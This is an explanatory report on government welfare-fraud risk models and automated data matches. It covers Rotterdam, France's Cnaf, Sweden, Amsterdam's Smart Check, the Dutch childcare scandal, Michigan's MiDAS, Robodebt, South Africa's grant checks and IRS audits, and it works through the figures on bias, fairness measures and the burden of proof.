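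In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe nearly two years of requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam released a working model, along with the code that built it and a list of its inputs. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The web file behind the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names. The records didn't show whom the city had found to be breaking the rules.

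The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood, past relationships, roughly 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was a gradient boosting model, the same general type that Black and colleagues tried on tax returns. It ran each person through 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female. Each tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and their combined result was a score between 0 and 1.

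Braun and colleagues tested every input in two ways. First, they scored the real records and counted how many people with a given trait had scores in the top tenth. Second, they changed the trait and compared the scores. For gender, they made two copies of the records, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else.

Age had the largest effect and could by itself move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth as otherwise identical people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to score in the top tenth as otherwise identical men.

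The two tests sometimes gave quite different results. In the real records, parents appeared in the top tenth at almost 1.7 times the rate expected from their numbers. When the team changed everyone's record to show one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from things that go along with having children, such as having been in a relationship, and deleting the input for children would have changed little. By contrast, the gender gap was smaller in the real records, where women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, than when only gender changed, where it was almost 0.02 higher. Something else about the women in the data was therefore lowering their scores.

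The team also built profiles from several traits at once. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. That ratio is close to a worst case because the team mostly chose traits it already knew would raise the score. Changing one trait at a time can also produce people who don't exist, such as a claimant over 60 with a small child, and a model's scores for them are weak evidence of how it scores real people. The team repeated its tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and got mostly similar results.

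### What Rotterdam's model had learned from

The city had found in a random sample that about 21 percent of welfare recipients had broken a rule. In the training data the share was about half, because the city had picked many of those people through anonymous tips or themed investigations. A themed investigation might cover every young man on welfare in one neighborhood. If tips turn up more violations than themed investigations, and people report women more often than men, a model trained on this data will rate women as higher risk even if both sexes break the rules equally often.

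Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up about 7 percent of the city's recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have included around 880. Age was by far the model's most important input, yet its training data contained almost no evidence about the people to whom it gave the highest scores for age. This is an example of the selective labels problem in a deployed system, although the city did include some randomly chosen people in the data.

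According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50 percent better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find 21 violations per 100 people, investigators would find about 32 among 100 people chosen by the model, and none among the other 68. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who looked at the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That slightly understates the improvement, but the gain is small for a system that ranked people by their language and relationships.

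The word "fraud" is also used broadly here. Recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city said the model was meant to find unreported changes quickly, before people build up debts. Some unreported changes are honest mistakes, as are some improper payments in the US.

Braun and colleagues didn't have the results of investigations, so they couldn't say whether the model was wrong about women or migrants more often than about others. Their evidence covers only who gets flagged, but that is enough to object to some inputs. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin, however well language predicts violations.

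Rotterdam largely agreed with the findings. It had paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city told Lighthouse it had changed the inputs four times before abandoning the model, and had concluded that language was an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The model's code included a script to test whether it flagged too many people of one gender, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. Rotterdam was designing a replacement model when the investigation was published, but declined to share the details.

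### France: a published formula

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, oversees local offices that pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Every month, its model scores each household's risk of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained partial code for old versions of the model, but Cnaf refused to release the version it was using. On January 15, 2026, Cnaf published the code of a new model that it had started using that month.

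Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the model's target as an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. The model is a logistic regression, which Cnaf chose because anyone can see how much each input counts. It has two versions. One uses 17 inputs and covers months before a 2025 reform, when claimants filled in their own quarterly income statements. The other uses 11 and covers later months, when the statements come with income already filled in. The final score is a weighted combination of the two versions' scores.

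Cnaf left out nationality, gender, address, past checks and website use. It kept income and benefits received because it sees no way to predict errors in means-tested benefits without them. The newer version also uses how often and by how much a claimant lowers the income shown on the form. That is a sensible way to look for people who hide earnings, but a claimant whose employer reported too much also has to lower the figure to get the right benefit.

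Each input has an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a legal brief it filed with 14 other organizations, lists many of these ratios. In the older version of the model, an in-work benefit of more than €250 a month multiplies the odds by 2.7, and total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month multiply them by 1.5. Being in a situation where child support might be due multiplies them by 1.9, whether or not the claimant declares any.

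Suppose a household with none of these traits has a 5 percent chance of an overpayment, or odds of 1 to 19. A separated mother with all three has odds 2.7 × 1.5 × 1.9 = 7.7 times as high, which makes her chance about 29 percent. A household that differs from the first only in earning twice the minimum wage has half the first household's odds, or a chance of about 2.6 percent. The model has no input for being a single parent, but its child support input probably partly acts as a proxy.

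### Single parents in the French scores

Cnaf has also measured which groups get high scores. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of its ethics committee's working group, gives these figures for single parents:

| Group of households | Share who are single parents |
|---|---|
| Those with long, large overpayments | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
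| Top 5% of scores, new model, before pre-filled forms | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model, with pre-filled forms | 40% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

Among single parents, 31 percent had a long overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households. Together with the first row of the table, these figures imply that single parents are about 16 percent of households and that roughly 16 percent of other households had a long overpayment. Single parents were therefore about twice as likely as other households to have had a long overpayment, but about five times as likely to be in the top 1 percent of scores.

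That doesn't prove the model wrongly flags single parents too often. A ranking puts the cases with the highest predicted risk first, and a group with twice as many overpayments can have more than twice as many of the easiest ones to predict. But the model might instead rate ordinary single parents too high. Comparing the results of checks for each group would settle the question. The working group asked Cnaf to collect data on how local offices use the new model.

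According to the minutes, single parents make up a smaller share of those checked as the agency works further down the list. They would be about half if it checked 1 percent of households, or 138,000, and 40 to 43 percent if it checked 5 percent, or 690,000. The group described this as making the effects less concentrated, and Cnaf expects to check well over 1 percent as the reform frees up staff. But wider checking would be less fair to single parents if fairness is measured by burden instead of share. The number checked would rise from about 69,000 to somewhere near 285,000, and a single parent's chance of a check would rise from about 3 percent to about 13 percent.

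Members of the group also asked how a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000, would change who gets flagged. Cnaf replied that it would have to build a complete second model to find out, which it considered too much work. The studies of US tax audits suggest that the target can matter more than anything else in the model, so it is a pity that Cnaf didn't build the second one. Cnaf also says the checks find money that the agency owes to claimants. They may well do so, but a model built to find overpayments will find underpayments only by accident.

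### The case before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net and its partners challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, reports that ten more organizations had joined the case by January 2026, bringing the total to 25, and that the national ombudsperson had sent the court an opinion confirming discrimination.

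Cnaf and the claimants disagree about whether the score is a decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit score can count as one if it strongly influences what a lender does. Cnaf says that an inspector decides whether to open a check and weighs other factors, such as how to organize a round of home visits. The claimants reply that inspectors work from lists sorted by score. The minutes contain evidence for both sides. Under the 2018 model, inspectors checked nearly all of the top 1 percent of files, but they left 37 percent of files with scores of 0.9 or more unchecked for a year. These figures can both be true if many more than 1 percent of files score at least 0.9.

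The other dispute is about discrimination. The claimants cite an internal Cnaf study from October 2025, which found that single mothers, unemployed people, low-income households and couples with a foreign partner are among the groups overrepresented in the top 5 percent of scores under both the old and new models. Neither gender nor nationality is an input, just as race isn't an input in the IRS's Dependent Database. According to the claimants, Cnaf told the court that its study was not reliable or significant. They answer that the study covered everyone claiming benefits in 2024, which rules out sampling error, although a complete count of high scorers can't show who had been overpaid.

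Cnaf argues that it needs the inputs anyway to calculate benefits, that the model flags fewer households with no income at all, and that random checks would simply put pressure on different people. The claimants accept that the agency needs these facts to calculate benefits, but object to its using them to investigate people. This dispute matters more than the one over odds ratios, because any accurate model of errors in means-tested benefits will flag poor people more than rich ones. The court has to decide whether that is discrimination and, if so, whether the purpose justifies it.

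Cnaf also points out that model-based checks were under 1 percent of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. But most of those were automatic data matching, and the model chose 6.5 percent, or about 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out.

The written phase of the case was due to end in January 2026, and the claimants expected a hearing that spring. They had still not seen the inputs of the 2018 model, the version in use when Cnaf refused their request to stop using it, so they asked the court to rule on the new model if it rejected their main case. In an April press file, Cnaf (2026) still defended the new model as a way of paying people the right amount.

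### Sweden: results without a model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. The agency refused to disclose how the model worked, saying the information would help people cheat. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the results of investigations from 2017 from the government inspectorate that oversees the agency, and published their analysis in 2024. The outside investigators in Rotterdam had lacked this kind of data.

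The data covered 6,129 people, of whom the model had picked 5,082 and the agency had chosen 1,047 at random. The random group lets outsiders compare how often the model picks people with correct claims from different groups, without seeing the model. For example, if foreign-born parents made up 20 percent of the people with correct claims in the random group but 40 percent of those the model picked, they would be picked at 2 times their share (40/20). Other parents with correct claims would be picked at 0.75 times theirs (60/80). A foreign-born parent with a correct claim would therefore be about 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as another parent with a correct claim.

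With the real data, the journalists found that the model disproportionately picked women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. Among people who had done nothing wrong, it also picked members of these groups more often than others. This is stronger evidence than Rotterdam's or France's, because a group's higher error rate can't by itself explain why the model more often picks members who made no errors, unless it has no better way to distinguish them from members who did.

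Without the model, outsiders can't tell which input caused the wrongful flags or test a fix. Lack of access to the model also limited the simulations of US audits. The sample of 1,047 is small once it is divided by origin and education. For a group that makes up 20 percent of the sample, the margin of error on that share is about 2.4 percentage points, and it grows when the comparison leaves out people whose claims were wrong.

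The agency maintained that its system complied with Swedish law. Amnesty International called on the agency to shut it down. Sweden's privacy regulator later opened an inquiry, and the agency had reportedly stopped using the model by the end of 2025.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to deal with such problems before using a model. It began developing one called Smart Check after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the country wary of fraud algorithms. Smart Check would select which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers had been making. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

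MIT Technology Review (2025) investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

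In early tests the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality more often than others, although nationality wasn't one of its inputs. In response, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. In the standard version of this method, each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and result that would be expected if group and result were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

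Suppose investigators looked at 400 migrants and 600 other people and found errors in 240 cases from each group. The overall error rate is 48 percent, so with no link between group and result there would be 192 migrants with errors. Each of the 240 real ones therefore counts as 192/240, or 0.8 of a case. Here are all the weights:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
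| Migrants with errors | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| Migrants without errors | 160 | 208 | 1.30 |
| Others with errors | 240 | 288 | 1.20 |
| Others without errors | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |

After weighting, both groups have an error rate of 48 percent, so inputs that merely distinguish migrants from other people are less useful to the model. The method equalizes the rates whether the original difference came from biased investigators or from a real difference in errors, since the two can't be separated using the records.

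On past cases, reweighting made the rates of wrongful flags similar across groups. In 2023, the city tested the reweighted model in a live pilot on about 1,600 applications. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, reversing the earlier bias by nationality. It also wrongly flagged women more often than men, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund lists among the reasons the city scrapped the system. The model also failed to meet the city's goal of finding more errors than caseworkers did, with fewer investigations.

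Nobody knows exactly why the results changed. The reweighting was based on people the city had chosen to investigate in the past, who differ from welfare applicants as a whole, so a correction that was right for the first group could go too far in the second. Reweighting by nationality also doesn't specifically correct bias against women. The pilot was small, too, so chance may have played a part. If the model flagged 400 of the 1,600 applicants and was wrong about half of them, there would be 200 wrongful flags. Split equally, that is about 50 for each combination of sex and nationality, which is few enough for chance to produce sizable differences.

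### Choosing between measures of fairness

The city had to define fairness before it could test for it, and it gave the most weight to spreading wrongful flags equally across groups. Other definitions were available, but no model that makes mistakes can satisfy all of them when one group's claims contain errors more often than another's.

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 300 applications contain errors, and in group B, 150 do. Suppose a model finds 40 percent of the errors in each group and is right about half of the people it flags:

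| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 300 | 150 |
| Errors the model finds | 120 | 60 |
| Correct applications it flags | 120 | 60 |
| Share of correct applications flagged | 17% | 7% |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to have an error in both groups, and applicants with errors are equally likely to be caught. But applicants without errors are more than twice as likely to be investigated if they are in group A.

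The city could require stronger evidence to flag applications from group A, so that the model flags only 50 of the group's correct applications, or 7 percent. Honest applicants in both groups would then be equally likely to be flagged. But if the model found 75 of the 300 errors in group A, it would miss 75 percent of them, compared with 60 percent in group B. An applicant from group B could fairly complain that the model flags their group on weaker evidence, since only half of those flagged have errors, compared with 60 percent in group A.

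As with the threshold for checking a claim, the right choice depends on how much an investigation harms an honest person.

### Two readings of the pilot

Critics of fraud scoring see Amsterdam as proof that such scoring can't be made fair. Few agencies are likely to try harder than the city did. It left out sensitive inputs, chose a model its staff could inspect, tested for bias and corrected what it found, but the system was still "not fair and effective", according to the account published by the Pulitzer Center.

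The other reading is that the tests worked. The city set the model's targets in advance, tried it on a limited number of real applications, saw that it fell short and stopped. The official Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. Rotterdam, by contrast, had a bias test in its code but never ran it, and used its models for about four years.

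The second reading has better support, because the failure of one model trained on a few thousand investigations doesn't prove that every such model will fail. But the critics are right that agencies need more than a bias test on old cases to justify using a model, since Smart Check looked fair on past cases but not on new ones.

Stopping the model didn't make the selection of applicants fair either, since it left the choice to caseworkers, whose judgments can also be biased. Their judgments are harder to test than a model's because nobody can have a caseworker assess the same 1,600 applications twice with only the applicants' gender changed.

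### After the flag

In Rotterdam, some people the model picked only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of benefits altogether. Lighthouse and WIRED worked with a local newspaper to find people the algorithm had flagged. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly. Her story shows what can happen after someone is flagged, but not how often it happens.

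The French working group asked Cnaf to report separately on document checks and in-person checks. Cnaf also planned to wait at least 24 months between two checks of the same household starting in March 2026, up from 12 or 18 months, which could reduce the burden on some families.

Comparing scores would not reveal differences in how an agency treats people after flagging them. If an agency flagged retired couples and single mothers at the same rate, but wrote to the couples and visited the mothers at home, none of the tests of flagging in Rotterdam or France would detect the difference.

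## What public inquiries and courts established about large failures

Parliamentary inquiries, regulators and courts can demand files and question officials, so they can trace what happened to claimants after a system flagged them, including repayment demands, fines and appeals. They have done so after large failures in the Netherlands, Michigan, Australia and South Africa.

The Dutch data protection authority's power to demand files helped it get a more accurate account of how the tax administration picked childcare benefit claims for extra checks. In July 2017 the administration wrote to the authority that it did not use nationality to pick them. The authority demanded records and inspected the benefits office in April 2019. That month the office's director conceded that the administration's earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete.

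### The Dutch risk model

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for about 583,000 Dutch households. The benefits office, then part of the tax administration, paid in advance, before it could check much, and reclaimed any overpayment later. Political pressure to find fraud had been growing since 2011, and it increased after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and gave them a little cash.

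From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a model every month to score new and amended claims for childcare and housing benefit. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. It learned from past examples of correct and incorrect claims, and used several dozen inputs, such as the distance between home and nursery, to give each claim a score from 0 to 1. Staff checked, in principle, every claim that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring claims below that. They couldn't see which inputs had raised a score.

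One input to the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Records document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it began in 2013. The office dropped it after retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors. Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can claim the benefit, but the model had no input for lawful residence. The authority ruled that using nationality was unlawful, because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory, because it had no objective justification. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million in total, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

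The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter from the state secretary for finance to the lower house of parliament, reports that the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number to show how long they had been in the country. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked after the model picked them. The letter also corrected what the government had told parliament four months earlier, acknowledging that the office had passed risk scores to staff who investigated organized fraud.

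### From a missing paper to full repayment

A caseworker, not the Dutch model, made every decision to stop a benefit. But the caseworker did not know why the claim had been flagged, and the rules left little room for judgment. Until the end of 2019, a caseworker could stop childcare benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or the parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

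In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the benefits office often demanded full repayment. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €10 might have to repay the full amount. In DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, said the law had not required this. The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, had approved it anyway.

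Parents also had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without knowing what was in doubt, so they could send every document they had and still fail. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes parents who asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing and got no answer.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of its own files for the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer), found that many parents didn't get a second chance to reply to requests for evidence. In a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had picked, staff sent 448 letters asking for evidence and got no complete reply to 221. The law required a reminder before the office stopped a benefit, but staff sent only 71 reminders. In some procedures, they stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder. The sample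 deliberately included a mix of outcomes, so these shares don't describe all claims, but they show how the office could decide against parents who didn't reply, much as the IRS does in a default audit.

The office could refuse a payment plan to people it labeled as having acted with "intent or gross negligence." At times it applied this label automatically to any debt above a certain amount. It labeled about 12 percent of the childcare claims that the model had picked, compared with 0.9 percent of the housing claims. The study suggests that the automatic rule may explain the difference. If so, requiring full repayment made parents more likely to be labeled because it increased their debts.

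The DutchNews article *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

### How much of the harm came from the model

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes how an anti-fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The office's records suggest the model played a smaller part in the harm.

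The model selected almost 93,000 claims from more than 80,000 people, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. By January 2024, the government had recognized about 5,500 of those people as victims of the scandal. Recognized victims received about €40,400 each on average, and more than €1.7 billion in total by the end of 2025, according to the government's answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 recognized parents, so the model had selected roughly one in eight of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the 5,500 excludes people recognized after January 2024.

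The office's study also compared the cases the model picked with claims that staff had checked for other reasons, such as a large benefit. In the childcare samples, 146 of 500 people picked by the model were recognized victims, as were 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Staff sent reminders more often in the model's cases, but the study found no sign that they handled those cases more harshly. Two outside professors reviewed the work, but the office's own staff examined the files and didn't judge whether any decision had been right. The comparison group also faced the same strict rules. The study is decent evidence that the model didn't make treatment worse, but it doesn't show whether the model picked the right people.

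Other ways of selecting people could be even more unequal than the model. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that in 2014 the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.4 times those of other people under the model, 5.6 times in checks of large benefits and 16.1 times in investigations of suspected organized fraud. Staff in those investigations sometimes looked up applicants' nationalities. The ratios don't show how many of the selected claims were wrong, but they suggest that removing the model would not have made selection fair.

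### Parliament's findings and compensation in 2026

A first Dutch parliamentary committee found in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unparalleled wrong" (DutchNews, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The committee held ministers, officials, parliament and judges partly responsible. A second committee questioned witnesses under oath in 40 hearings and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024).

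The second committee traced the harm to laws that made claimants responsible for complicated information and treated small mistakes as fraud. Administrative courts knew the results were devastating but failed to protect people. Agencies also had a financial reason to look for fraud even where there was none, because their budget plans counted on reclaimed benefits. The committee criticized the risk profiling as one failing among many and warned that the underlying causes were still there.

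The number of families harmed is still in dispute. More than 69,000 parents had applied for redress by October 2024, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). In June 2026, NL Times (2026) reported that the newspaper NRC had found about 20,000 parents who received compensation they weren't entitled to, which would come to at least €600 million at the minimum payment of €30,000. The ministry replied that it couldn't tell without reassessing every file. Officials had believed parents who said they never received a letter from the office, because they assumed its records of letters were incomplete.

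Counts of children taken from affected families also differ. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gives more than 1,600, and the article about the indebted couple gives 3,104. Neither figure shows how many removals the debts caused.

About 60 percent of recognized parents received the minimum after their main assessment. The government had finished nearly all of these assessments by the end of 2025, according to its progress report in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Payments for further losses are much slower. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that one foundation was handling about 300 requests a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent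 an offer by the end of 2027. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), cites a ruling by a court in The Hague, published on November 25, 2026, that held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency often involved no caseworker at all. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million. An explainer from the University of Michigan's public policy school (2024) links the agency's adoption of the system to the 2008 recession, which had left the agency $3.8 billion in debt to the federal government by 2010.

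MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of how the system worked. When the records didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, or chose an answer that the system treated as an admission, it recorded fraud. The system also spread earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who claimed benefits in January and started a job in February could appear to have hidden wages in January.

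A mismatch can come from an employer's mistake or a misunderstood form, so it is only a reason to ask a question. State law allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment, so a $3,000 mismatch could become a $15,000 debt. According to the official statement on the later settlement (Michigan Attorney General, 2022), the agency seized wages and tax refunds without due process. The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the state admitted failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

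*State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (Michigan Public, 2017) reported that an early review found 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong and had affected more than 20,000 people. A larger review, described by Charette (2018) in *IEEE Spectrum*, found that 85 percent of about 40,000 findings made by the system alone were wrong. The error rate was lower, at 44 percent, for about 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. Someone cleared of fraud might still have been overpaid, so the data match itself may have been right more often than the fraud findings were.

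Appeals corrected few of these errors in time. State auditors found in 2016 that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they couldn't appeal before the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, only 8 percent of the agency's fraud findings were upheld.

Claimants sued in 2015. The state argued that it didn't owe them damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive money (Michigan Public, 2022). The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered only people whose money or property the agency first seized on or after March 9, 2015, and the lawyers identified about 8,100 of them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That is about $2,500 each before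 legal fees. Most of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system accused got nothing from the settlement.

### Two data matches without a risk score

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and compared benefit claimants' yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks. If the figures differed and the claimant didn't supply old payslips, the government divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the claimant had earned that amount every two weeks. Suppose a student earned nothing while on benefits from July to December, then earned A$26,000 in a job from January to June. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every two weeks all year, so she appears to have failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits, even though her reports were correct.

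A debt could be false even when the tax data behind it was accurate. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging had no valid legal basis. It had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The court approved a settlement in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

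In July 2023, a royal commission with power to compel documents and witnesses called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and that the proposal to cabinet left the warning out. Tribunal members had also rejected averaged debts in individual appeals. The government neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the scheme, so winning an appeal helped only the person who had brought it.

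South Africa's system refused payments instead of reclaiming them. The Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month (about $23), began in May 2020 for people with almost no income. Regulations from 2022 allowed only online applications and relied on automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. Appeals were online too. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022, though changes in who qualified may explain some of the fall.

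The groups that challenged the system put its database error rate at 33 percent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 percent, according to allAfrica. If both figures are right, almost nobody whom the database wrongly excluded got the grant by appealing. In January 2025, the North Gauteng High Court struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorized the automated checks, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026 and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The government says that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, which is a serious objection to a larger grant but a weaker one to correcting the bank checks.

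### When an agency treats a flag as a finding

Only the Dutch case involved a learned risk score, and most of the Dutch victims appear to have come from other checks. The four systems resemble each other more closely in what happened after selection:

| System | Fault in selection | Penalty | Burden of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | Nationality in the score | Full repayment for small errors | On parents, often without reasons | Courts upheld full repayment |
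| MiDAS | Earnings spread over a quarter | Up to four times the overpayment | On claimants, by questionnaire | Poor notice, missed deadlines |
| Robodebt | Yearly income averaged | A debt that might not exist | On claimants, with old payslips | Wins didn't change the scheme |
| South African grant | Any deposit counted as income | Loss of the grant | On applicants | Online only, rarely successful |

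Shifting the burden of proof to claimants can do a lot of damage even when the flags are fairly accurate. Suppose a data match flags 1,000 claims, of which 700 are wrong and 300 are correct. If staff ask for evidence, send reminders and drop the case when the evidence is unclear, the 300 honest claimants mainly lose time. Now suppose the agency treats silence as fraud, half of the honest claimants fail to reply, and each of them owes $15,000 on a $3,000 claim. The match is just as accurate, but those 150 people owe a total of $2.25 million.

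The expected harm to an honest claimant is then at least $7,500. Under the earlier threshold rule, with the same gain and cost per check, a check is worth making only if the claim has more than a 72 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 26 percent when the harm was $1,000. A match that is right 70 percent of the time therefore doesn't justify a check.

### Inquiries as a sample of failures

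Governments open inquiries after a scandal, so inquiries, like operational audits, examine cases chosen because something seemed wrong. They provide little evidence of how many selection models or data matches go wrong. An agency that resolves mismatches by phone and corrects its mistakes is unlikely to face an inquiry. Other agencies may have harmed people but escaped investigation because those people never found a lawyer, a journalist or others who had been affected. The Dutch committee's warning that a similar scandal "could happen again tomorrow" is a judgment about causes and can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

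Inquiries are also better at identifying faults than at measuring how much each one contributed. The Dutch committee blamed all three branches of government, but nobody can observe what would have happened in the 2010s with a fairer model and the same recovery rule, or with the same model and a fairer rule. The benefits office's comparison of 2,400 files is the closest substitute in any of the four cases, but it excluded people who were never checked.

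## What inspectors and agencies found when they examined selection models

Inspectors can examine a selection model while it is in use, without waiting for the kind of scandal that prompts an inquiry. GAO did this in its 2024 review of how the IRS chooses which returns claiming refundable credits to audit. Its staff read the Dependent Database's specifications and the notes of yearly review meetings, and questioned the officials who run the system. They concluded that the way the IRS measures success could be steering audits toward people who don't answer letters.

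### An unanswered letter counts as a success

The IRS aims for a low no-change rate, but it counts every default audit as a change if it has frozen the refund. Default audits include those of people who never replied or sent too little information, as well as those of people who never signed the final report to agree with the result.

Suppose the IRS closes 1,000 audits. In 300 of them the taxpayer never replies, a share within the 25 to 36 percent range for Dependent Database audits from 2017 to 2022. Of the other 700 audits, 100 end with no change, so the recorded no-change rate is 10 percent. If half of the taxpayers who never replied were eligible, another 150 claims were correct, which brings the total to 250 and the true rate to 25 percent.

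GAO asked the IRS to calculate the rate in three ways. Suppose another 200 people in the example send too little, so that silence accounts for 60 percent of default audits, about the same as in 2023:

| No-change rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All audits | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Without people who never replied | 100 / 700 | 14% |
| Without any default audits | 100 / 500 | 20% |

Leaving people out of the calculation amounts to assuming that they were right as often as the people who remain. In the example, the silent taxpayers were right half the time, so even the highest of the three rates is too low.

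The IRS answered that past research did not suggest many of the taxpayers who didn't respond were eligible. If only one in ten were, the true rate in the example would be 13 percent, close to the one in seven that research audits suggest for returns of this kind. The guess that half were eligible is therefore probably too high. But GAO says the IRS's research addressed the question only "to some degree", and even if the average is low, the share could differ widely between groups.

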